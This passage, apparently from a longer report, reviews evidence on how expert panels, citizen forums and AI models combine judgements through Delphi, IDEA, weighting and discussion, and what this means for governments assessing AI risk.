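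The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Experts first investigate the question alone and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. Giving the extremes first should make them consider how they might be wrong. They then discuss the anonymous estimates, by email or face to face, with a facilitator who draws out opposing reasons and clears up ambiguous wording. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst aggregates these, often by taking the mean. Experts may reveal their first estimate by defending it, but the second is anonymous, so they can change their minds without embarrassment or keep their view without having to argue for it.

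*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the protocol to AI. Experts estimate each quantity in a model of how harm could occur, for AI systems at different levels of capability. They explain their estimates in writing, then discuss them and estimate again.

Suppose the government's five advisers use IDEA, and their first estimates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.35. The facilitator asks for the reasons behind the highest and lowest. The adviser who answered 0.80 says that she has seen a test in which the system broke into a protected network without help. The others did not know about this test. They question her about how realistic it was, and then everyone estimates again: 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.46. The Brier scores of the two means, where lower is better, are:

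| | Mean estimate | Score if the attack happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.35 | (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 | (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225 |
| After discussion | 0.46 | (0.46 − 1)² = 0.2916 | (0.46 − 0)² = 0.2116 |

The discussion improves the score by 0.1309 if the attack happens and worsens it by 0.0891 if it does not. If the true chance of an attack is *q*, the average improvement is

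0.1309*q* − 0.0891(1 − *q*) = 0.22*q* − 0.0891

This is positive when *q* is above 0.405, halfway between the two means. One outcome therefore cannot show whether the discussion helped, and neither can the narrower spread of estimates, since the advisers would also have converged if they had merely deferred to a confident colleague.

The choice of average matters too. The median of the first estimates is only 0.25, because a median ignores how far away the highest and lowest estimates are. This helps when an adviser exaggerates to please his employer, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses medians in the first round to limit the effect of outliers. But here the outlier was the only person who had seen the test, so a group that took the median without discussion would have lost most of what she knew.

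### How much Delphi and IDEA improve estimates

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. Twelve studies found that Delphi groups also did better than simple combinations of estimates from people who never interacted, while two found that they did worse and two found ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

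These comparisons come closest to testing the procedural view directly, but only eight studies made the comparison with ordinary groups, and a simple count ignores how large or careful each study was. The laboratory versions also differed considerably from Delphi as its inventors intended it, for example in the panellists' expertise. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that researchers often left out relevant conditions, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the method produced the gains.

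Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. They asked 76 people to predict quantities such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and later compared their answers to 13 questions with measurements. After discussion, six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. Participants also gave ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time. The groups' averaged ranges contained it 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after.

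Some of the improvement came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, then changed this to 0.6 after seeing the group's answers. The true figure was 0.14. Correcting such mistakes is valuable, but it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the reef. The gains were also uneven. When a group's best estimate changed, it became more accurate only about half the time (a median of 52%).

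Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used IDEA to predict which published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Their work was part of the repliCATS project, which has since used the method on thousands of claims. Five groups of five people judged 25 findings, and their average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 84% of them. First-round Brier scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, and discussion reduced the average score by 0.03. Of the individual estimates, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same.

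In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) advise caution about the 84% because some participants may already have known how the repeat studies turned out. Neither the reef study nor this one had a group that estimated twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from simply making a second estimate.

A harder test gave worse results. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports predictions about whether findings from early pandemic research that had not been peer reviewed would replicate. Because the findings were new and uncertain, they are a better comparison for a novel technology than most of this evidence. Researchers repeated 29 of the studies with samples large enough for a fair test. Groups of people experienced in judging research classified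 69% of these claims correctly before discussion and 64% after, while groups of undergraduates improved from 59% to 66%.

Nineteen of the 29 findings held up, so anyone predicting that all of them would have been right 66% of the time. The experienced groups did slightly better than this crude rule before discussion, but neither kind of group beat it afterwards. A separate survey with no discussion was right 72% of the time, and a forecast calculated from the original studies' statistical significance was right 76% of the time. With only 29 claims, these differences could easily be chance. Still, they give no sign that IDEA helps much when participants know little about the subject, as was often true of the experienced groups here, since no procedure can reveal a test result that none of the participants has seen.

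*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares repliCATS with prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome and researchers read the market price as a probability. On 37 findings, repliCATS was right 68% of the time and the markets 73%, though both figures are quite uncertain. The two methods were equally good at giving higher probabilities to the findings that replicated. A market is also a procedure, and it lets people act on private doubts without persuading a committee. The result is therefore compatible with the view that procedure matters, but it gives no reason to prefer a structured discussion to a market.

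Structured deliberation need not be slow. The repliCATS groups spent about 15 minutes discussing each finding, while the reef groups exchanged comments over ten days, and both improved modestly. The tasks were too different to compare properly, but a gain evidently did not require long discussion. The reef exercise took five weeks by email, and Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace it. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who run medical trials, allows two to six weeks for the exercise and two weeks to four months to prepare it. A government could do much of that preparation before it needed an answer.

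None of these studies varied both the rules and the length of the discussion. Their evidence that good rules help is stronger than their evidence that extra time does not help.

### Giving better judges more weight

A simple average gives careless and careful experts equal weight. Choosing the careful ones by reputation doesn't solve this. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.

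Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed testing the experts instead. In his method, called the classical model, experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. The analyst scores each expert on how well their answers fit these percentages and how narrow their ranges are, multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and drops those whose answers fit too badly. The remaining experts' answers to the real question then count in proportion to their weights.

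On 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect the truth to fall below her low value once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once. Suppose Anna's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, while Ben's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Ben is badly overconfident, since half of the true answers lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them. Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.83 for Anna and 0.00014 for Ben. Even if Ben's precision score is twice Anna's because his ranges are narrower, her weight is about 3,000 times his.

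Weights this unequal are one of the main objections to the method. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that in many cases all the weight goes to a single expert. It adds that test questions take extra work and are hard to choose well. If a panel on AI risk gave nearly all the weight to one person, its accuracy would depend heavily on whether the test questions resembled the real one.

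Performance weights are useful only if some experts are consistently better than others. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) examined 44 professional studies and, for each, built 1,000 imaginary panels by randomly mixing the experts' answers. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panels should have looked like the mixed ones. The real experts' statistical accuracy was significantly better than that of the mixed panels, which suggests that experts differ in skill.

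It is less clear that weighting improves the group's answer. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights scored better in 32 of them on the questions the analysts had used to set the weights, as one would expect. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on most of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights scored better in 26 studies. But the score rewards precision as well as accuracy. On the new questions, the performance-weighted ranges were much more precise than the equally weighted ones but matched the stated percentages less well. An official who fears a rare disaster may prefer the wider ranges, because one that is too narrow could leave the disaster out.

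Testing experts is also harder for a novel risk, because nobody knows the answers to questions about disasters of a kind that has never happened. Analysts can instead ask experts to predict how AI systems will score on a benchmark next year, but people who are good at that may have no special skill in judging how criminals will use the systems. The test would still expose some overconfident experts before a government relies on them.

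### Analysts' checklists and devil's advocates

Some procedures sound sensible but do not work. Richards Heuer, who worked for the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation. Analysts using it list all plausible hypotheses, mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Intelligence agencies taught the technique for years with little evidence that it improved judgement.

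David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 British intelligence analysts in a 2018 study. Half learned the technique and used it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses, while the others used whatever approach they liked. The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate. One possible reason is that marking evidence as consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis discards information about how strong the evidence is.

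The researchers then used arithmetic to improve the same analysts' answers. Exactly one hypothesis had to be true, but some analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Adjusting each person's probabilities so that they did, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. This rule for combining judgements afterwards helped far more than the rule for how each analyst should think. The result supports the claim that procedure matters, but it also shows that an elaborate procedure can be useless.

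Devil's advocacy, in which a group appoints a member to argue against its preferred option, has a better record. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups of business students who used it made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. That difference might matter to a government that needs several ministries to carry out a policy.

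Real disagreement seems to work better still. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) put 201 managers and other employees into groups of three to work on a business decision. In some groups, all three members had already chosen the same option, and in others one preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they favoured, and a genuine dissenter reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, an appointed devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for their original view, whereas a sincere dissenter led them to think about both sides.

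Colleagues can discount a devil's advocate because they know she is playing a part, and she may stop arguing once they seem to have answered her. A panel on a new technology should therefore include people who already disagree about it, and appoint a devil's advocate only if it can't find any. The disagreement will be unpleasant. Members with fixed public positions may also resist changing their minds, as the experienced Danish councillors did, so it would help to collect their estimates privately before the discussion.

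### AI as a mediator

Delphi and IDEA produce numbers, but many groups need to agree on a text. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of an AI mediator for this purpose. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions should rest on free discussion between equals.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members criticise that statement in writing, and the system drafts new versions that address their criticisms. Members contribute privately and don't talk to each other, so nobody can dominate the discussion.

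More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. They preferred the AI system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also incorporated minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority view.

However, the system did not check facts, so if all the members of a group shared a mistake, they could have endorsed a clear and fair statement of it. Groups can also agree on vague wording that leaves their disagreement unresolved. For example, five advisers who disagree about whether to ban an AI system might all endorse "strong and proportionate safeguards". Whoever controls the model could also bias the drafts, and members who see only the finished statements might not notice.

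Public acceptance is another obstacle. In a survey experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025), 1,850 people in Germany read about deliberation run either by AI or by humans. People were less willing to take part in the AI version and expected it to be of lower quality. They had not tried it, and experience might change their minds, but a government that wants people to accept its decision can't assume they will welcome an AI mediator.

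*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) studied deliberation among AI models instead of people. In that study, sharing forecasts helped groups of different models slightly but did not help groups of identical models.

### Questions without numerical answers

The strongest evidence for structured deliberation comes from questions that have a correct answer, such as how many starfish a diver will count. Hemming and colleagues write that structured protocols cover only facts expressed as numbers and probabilities. In a separate article, Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that assessing risk also involves value judgements. Two officials can agree that the chance of a serious cyberattack involving an AI system is 46% and still disagree about whether to allow the system, because one cares more about the people it would help and the other about the people it would harm.

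Averaging is a poor way to settle a disagreement about values. If three advisers want to ban the system and two want no restrictions, a partial restriction may have the drawbacks of both policies and satisfy none of them. Averaging estimates is useful because people's errors partly cancel out, but if one adviser cares more about privacy than another, that difference is not an error that averaging could correct.

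Values also shape the choice of question, before anyone makes an estimate. Asking about a serious cyberattack within two years leaves out slower harms, such as a gradual loss of skilled staff, and someone has to decide what counts as serious. Structure can help a little. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants used IDEA to propose emerging issues, score them privately, discuss them and score them again. This gives more people a say in what the group considers, though the scores still reflect the priorities of the people the organisers invited.

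A sensible response is to divide the work. Experts can privately estimate how likely a harm is and how much a safeguard would reduce it, then give officials the full range of their answers. People with the authority to decide, or a representative group of those affected, can then argue openly about which risks are worth taking. They also need rules, so that the senior person doesn't always speak first, but they must be able to persuade each other, bargain and answer to the public, which anonymous questionnaires don't allow. The two tasks can't be completely separated, because an expert who fears a disaster may raise her estimate of its probability, and an official may dismiss an estimate because he dislikes the policy it supports.

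## Whether discussion improves on averaging separate judgements

Delphi and IDEA combine discussion with averaging, so their results don't show which of the two makes a group accurate. If most of the accuracy comes from averaging, a government could collect its advisers' estimates by email and take the mean without holding a meeting. Discussion is worthwhile only if it makes the group more accurate than that mean. Many studies only compare people's accuracy before and after they talk, which is an easier test to pass.

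### What a group gains without talking

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

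*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. The same calculation for eleven voters gives about 75%, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows, without any discussion among the voters.

The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than its individual members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more voters would lower that figure. A panel on a new technology could be in this position if most of its members have accepted the same misleading comparison with an older technology.

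Majority voting can make larger groups less accurate on hard questions, which is one reason to keep committees fairly small. Suppose each member is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, and a committee faces equal numbers of each. One person would be right on 65% of the questions, a majority of three on 66% and a majority of eleven on 62%. Compared with the group of three, the group of eleven gains little on the easy questions and loses a lot on the hard ones. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematics to show that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when tasks vary in difficulty as real ones do.

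Now suppose the eleven members who are each right 60% of the time discuss the question before voting. They learn from each other, and each becomes right 70% of the time, but the discussion also makes them always vote alike. The group is therefore right 70% of the time, compared with 75% if they had voted without discussion. If they had learned as much and still voted independently, the majority would have been right 92% of the time.

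Most groups fall somewhere in between. If the members vote as a bloc in a share *c* of cases and independently in the rest, the group's accuracy after discussion is

0.70*c* + 0.92(1 − *c*)

This beats the silent vote unless *c* is above roughly three-quarters, so discussion can help despite quite a lot of conformity if members learn something from it. If discussion raised each member's accuracy only to 65%, the limit on *c* would be about a half. The silent vote is also less accurate in practice than Condorcet's formula implies, because advisers who have never met may still have read the same newspapers and trained at the same universities.

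For numerical estimates there is an exact equivalent, the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true figure is 50 and two advisers estimate 20 and 60. Their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. Their mean estimate is 40, and its squared error is 100, which is the average squared error of 500 minus the estimates' variance of 400. If the advisers then talk and both settle on 40, the average member's squared error falls from 500 to 100, but the group's answer is still 40. A study reporting that discussion made individuals more accurate may have measured only this convergence on the mean.

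According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), the mean of a panel's forecasts is almost always better than the forecast of its average member, by an amount that depends on the members' expertise and independence. But the mean is seldom better than the best member's forecast. In nearly 10,000 comparisons of economic forecasts, *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that the crowd beat every individual in it less than 2% of the time, and beat most of them less than 70% of the time. Averaging protects a government from relying on a bad adviser, which is useful when the government can't tell which advisers are good.

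### What members leave unsaid

Discussion should have its greatest advantage when members know different things, since a vote can't combine facts that nobody has shared. Suppose four advisers must choose between two safeguards. Safeguard A has four advantages, and each adviser knows only one, different from the others'. Safeguard B has two, which all the advisers know. Each adviser alone counts two advantages for B and one for A. If they pooled what they knew, they would count four for A and two for B. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

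Groups are bad at finding information that only some of their members have. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for president of a student body. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split the information among members so that his strengths were hidden, 18% did. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups whose information was split this way were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information. The groups also talked far more about facts that everybody already had than about facts that only some members had.

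Shared facts are more likely to come up partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, the chance that somebody mentions a fact known to all four is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, compared with 40% for a fact only one member knows. People may then take the repetition as a sign that the shared facts matter most.

A silent vote would also fail in these experiments, because each member starts out preferring the wrong option, so they don't support voting without discussion, though they are sometimes cited for that purpose. They show that groups waste much of the benefit discussion could bring. In the studies that Lu and her colleagues reviewed, groups that brought out more of their members' separate information made better decisions. A chair could therefore ask every adviser to list in writing the evidence that others may not have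 seen.

Agreement after a discussion is a poor sign that a group has pooled its knowledge. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017) recruited experienced reviewers from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, and had four panels score the same grant applications. After discussing an application, the members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other. Reviewers often commented on how a colleague's score compared with the usual standard, and each panel seems to have developed its own standard.

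Nobody knew which applications deserved the money, so the study can't show whether discussion made the scores better or worse. But the panels' scores moved apart, so at least some of them must have moved away from the right score. If a government appointed one panel to judge an AI system, its members might firmly agree on a conclusion that another panel with the same evidence would firmly reject.

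### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarisation is the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further that way after discussion. In 2007 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported an experiment on 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Separate groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike.

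Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms. One is social comparison, in which people want to be at least as committed to the group's side as everyone else, so they move when they find out where the others stand. The other is the supply of arguments. In a group that mostly favours a ban, most of the arguments will be for a ban, and each listener will hear some of them for the first time. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both mechanisms operate, with arguments having the larger effect. The Colorado participants became more extreme even in anonymous statements of their views, so they were not just performing for the group.

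Polarisation can affect numerical judgements about harm too. Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had about 500 mock juries decide how much to fine companies that had injured people. 27% of the juries awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. The median of the jurors' separate figures would hardly ever be that high.

Moving to an extreme isn't always a mistake. Suppose three advisers begin with even odds that a system is dangerous, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the pieces are independent, the three advisers should multiply the odds when they meet:

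(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, which is a probability of about 93%

If three advisers start at even odds that a technology is dangerous, and each moves to 70% after reading a different, independent report, the reports together support a probability of about 93%. The advisers' average, 70%, is then too cautious. But if all three had read the same report, 70% would be right and 93% badly overconfident. The advisers can find out which case they are in only by discussing where their estimates came from, since averaging uses only the estimates themselves.

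The Colorado experiment had like-minded groups discuss heated issues with few rules. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, objects that it lacked a trained facilitator, a diverse membership and a structured agenda, which are nearly routine in organised deliberation. He cites a study in which like-minded groups had balanced briefing papers and four hours to talk, and their members changed their views thoughtfully instead of becoming more extreme. We should expect this result if one-sided arguments cause much of the polarisation, because the briefing papers supply the other side.

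This evidence is less reassuring about expert committees, which often have neither a facilitator nor balanced briefing papers. A safety team inside an AI company, or an office set up to promote the industry, may be as like-minded as one of the Boulder groups.

### Small groups that beat a large crowd

The best-known evidence in favour of discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), in which Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

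Across the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answers to questions that people had not discussed improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the larger gain from discussion.

However, a single group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's separate first answers. Discussion beat averaging only when the researchers also averaged across groups. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that people's estimates are too high by 10 on average, with a variance of 400. The expected squared error is the square of the shared bias plus the variance divided by the number of estimates, so for *n* people answering separately it is

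10² + 400/*n*

Five people have an expected squared error of 180. A huge crowd still has one of 100, because averaging can't remove a bias that everybody shares. Now suppose that discussion in groups of five reduces the bias to 6, but that the groups' answers vary a good deal, with a variance of 144. For *m* groups, the expected squared error is

6² + 144/*m*

One group's judgement has an expected squared error of 180, the same as the average of five people's separate judgements. The average of four groups' judgements has an expected squared error of 72, which is lower than that of any number of separate judgements averaged together.

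The results in Buenos Aires fit this pattern. Discussion reduced bias, made answers within each group more alike, and pushed different groups' answers further apart, as it did with the grant reviewers. But Navajas and colleagues averaged the groups' answers, whereas a funding agency normally sends each application to one panel. Averaging the answers people gave privately after the discussion was more accurate still, especially when each person came from a different group. The average of five such answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

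A government with twenty advisers might therefore do better to split them into four groups that hold separate discussions, then collect everyone's private estimates and average them. That would take no more of the advisers' time than one large meeting, and probably less.

The questions were about general knowledge, where a member who remembers a relevant fact can often convince the others. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together, rather than averaging their numbers or following the most stubborn person. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but would like another team to repeat it, and notes that a minute gives five people little time to discuss anything.

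Forecasting is closer to making decisions about new technology, because nobody knows the answer yet. In *Democratic Forecast*, Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues (2022) conclude that small groups also predict the future better than individuals and crowds.

The Good Judgment Project provides a larger test. It randomly assigned some of its volunteers to work alone and others to work in online teams, where they could share articles and question each other's reasoning. Each team member still entered a personal forecast, and the project combined them. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the combined forecasts of people working alone by about 10%. This is the most relevant comparison here, and it slightly favours discussion, but team members may also have worked harder because their teammates could see what they did.

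Putting the best forecasters together helped more. After each year, the project formed teams of superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate, and these teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares small groups of elite forecasters who worked in teams with others who traded in a market. The two systems were about equally accurate, and in both, a small elite crowd beat a larger, less select one. So choosing good forecasters seems to have mattered more than whether they exchanged arguments or bets.

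### Citizens and unfamiliar technology

In March 2008, 85 Americans in six cities began a month of deliberation about using nanotechnology and related sciences to enhance human abilities, for example with implants that connect brains to computers. The organisers of this National Citizens' Technology Forum gave them a balanced 61-page briefing. Participants met in local groups for a weekend, then questioned experts and talked across cities in nine two-hour online sessions. Each group then met again to write a report that all its members could accept.

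Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, compared participants' answers to a questionnaire before and after deliberation. On six factual questions, the average number correct rose from 4.0 to 5.3. On a stricter scale, which gave no credit for lucky guesses and deducted points for confident errors, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0 out of 12.

Their opinions also changed. The share with no view on whether the benefits of such enhancements would exceed the risks fell from 55% before the forum to 3% afterwards. The share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23% to 46%, and the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6% to 28%. Participants also distinguished more between uses. Support for implants that send information from one person's brain to another's fell from 31% to 11%, but support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%.

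Patrick Hamlett and Cobb argued in 2006 that structured deliberation could prevent groups from polarising, and the forum allowed a test of this. If the groups had polarised, each would have moved further towards the side it already favoured, and its members' views would have become more alike. On the balance of risks and benefits, only one of the six groups moved further in its original direction, and the range of opinion narrowed in only one. All six started fairly unworried, and the least worried group ended up the most worried. The groups were too small to support firm conclusions individually, but together they show little sign of polarisation.

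Cobb suggests this may be because people had no strong opinions to begin with, rather than because of the forum's rules. If so, it supports the case for starting early, before people have taken sides.

It is much harder to say whether the participants' new opinions were better. Nobody knows the correct level of worry about brain implants, and participants' knowledge did not predict their opinions or how those opinions changed. The participants had volunteered, and only 9% were Republicans. No comparison group read the briefing without meeting, so the reading may have produced most of the change.

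Other research suggests that it could have. Gastil describes a randomised trial by Kristin Carman and colleagues on the use of evidence in medicine, in which 961 people joined discussion groups and 377 only read the materials. The proportion of factual questions answered correctly rose by 8% among the readers and by 17% in the most intensive format, a three-day citizens' panel. Differences in attitudes were small. University students who discussed the ethics of nanotechnology in groups likewise had much the same attitudes afterwards as students who considered the same cases alone.

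On average, those students' attitudes became no more extreme in groups that agreed about nanotechnology at the start than in groups that disagreed. But students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait, were the most likely to become more extreme in like-minded groups and the least likely to do so in mixed ones. Appointing open-minded people to a panel may therefore do little to prevent more extreme views if they all begin with the same view.

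In a more recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy by asking people which of two statements about a little-known technology was true. One of the ten topics was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Participants read a debate between two AI models, judged the statements alone, and then talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes.

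The written debate seemed to help, though for these participants the gain could have been chance. Discussing it did not improve accuracy, since 63% were right before the conversation and 62% after it. The researchers calculated that if people had voted without talking, with more weight given to those who were more confident, the votes would have been right 65% of the time. This was the highest figure in the study, but it was too close to the others to show that voting is better. The conversation may not have helped because the participants had all read the same two arguments and had little left to tell each other.

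### Discussion among AI models

Researchers can run the same kind of test on AI models, with the advantage that they can make the members of a group identical. Schneider and Schramm gave groups of three models 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Each model made a forecast, saw the other forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then forecast again. Some groups had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others had three copies of one model. The models in a group either all had the same background information or each had a different part of it.

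They measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not, so lower is better. These are the scores for each group's median forecast:

| Group | Information | Before | After | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
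| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models with the same information improved by about 4%, which is roughly equivalent to raising the probability they typically gave to the outcome that occurred from 61% to 62%. Copies of one model did not improve.

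The evidence is weak despite the *p*-value of 0.017, because with four comparisons a common correction for chance findings would require a value below 0.0125. Dividing the information should also have made discussion more valuable, as in a hidden profile, but the gain was about the same size. This is probably because the extra information was of little use, since it did not make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate either. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether AI models are better than people at pooling what they know.

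Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI models as judges. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after deliberation. In panels of seven copies of one model, it fell from 51% to 48%, though that drop could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

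AI forecasters are now good enough for this to matter to governments. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to show which team was better. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026, when Metaculus scored 173 systems on 297 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on another benchmark.

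Better models account for much more of this progress than discussion between models could. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. A team of all 274 systems in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points. If several agencies consulted the same model, their agreement would be worth little more than one opinion, even if copies of the model discussed the question.

### Which groups gain from discussion

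Suppose that a share *r* of a group's members are right before they talk. Discussion then persuades a fraction *g* of those who are wrong to adopt the right answer, and a fraction *l* of those who are right to abandon it. The share who are right rises only if

*g*(1 − *r*) > *l* × *r*

If 60% of a group are right at the start, discussion raises that share only if members who are wrong are more than 1.5 times as likely to switch as members who are right. If 80% are right, members who are wrong must be more than four times as likely to switch. So the more accurate a group is at the start, the better its members must be at telling good arguments from bad ones for discussion to help.

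On some questions, people in a discussion can tell which answer is right. Anyone who hears the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem can check it, so hardly anyone is likely to abandon it. Talking in pairs also seemed to help the aid economists to read a table, but not to choose between gambles, which had no right answer to check. Forecasts fall in between, because a colleague can show that an estimate ignores a base rate but can't show whether the event will happen.

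When members can't check an argument, they may follow the majority instead. Carro and colleagues measured this in their AI panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their answer 17% of the time when they were right and corrected it only 9% of the time when they were wrong. In mixed panels of seven, which talked for just as long, the figures were 11% and 28%.

We can't assume that people behave like AI models, but the evidence from people is similar. Discussion helped most in the forecasting teams and the Buenos Aires groups, whose members could offer each other different facts and then record their own estimates. It helped little among people who had all read the same debate, and it made like-minded groups in Colorado more extreme.

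Making claims easier to check would help a panel on a new technology. An adviser who has seen an alarming safety test could bring the full record, so that colleagues don't have to choose between trusting her and trusting the majority.

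## Whether deliberation settles disagreement about AI risk

Advisers can share safety test results at a meeting, but nobody has results that show whether AI will cause a catastrophe later this century. Informed people give probabilities that differ more than a hundredfold. If deliberation could narrow that gap, governments would have a strong reason to fund more of it. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether deliberation has this effect.

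### Why honest forecasters might be expected to agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same priors, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. The theorem assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule and that their rationality is also common knowledge.

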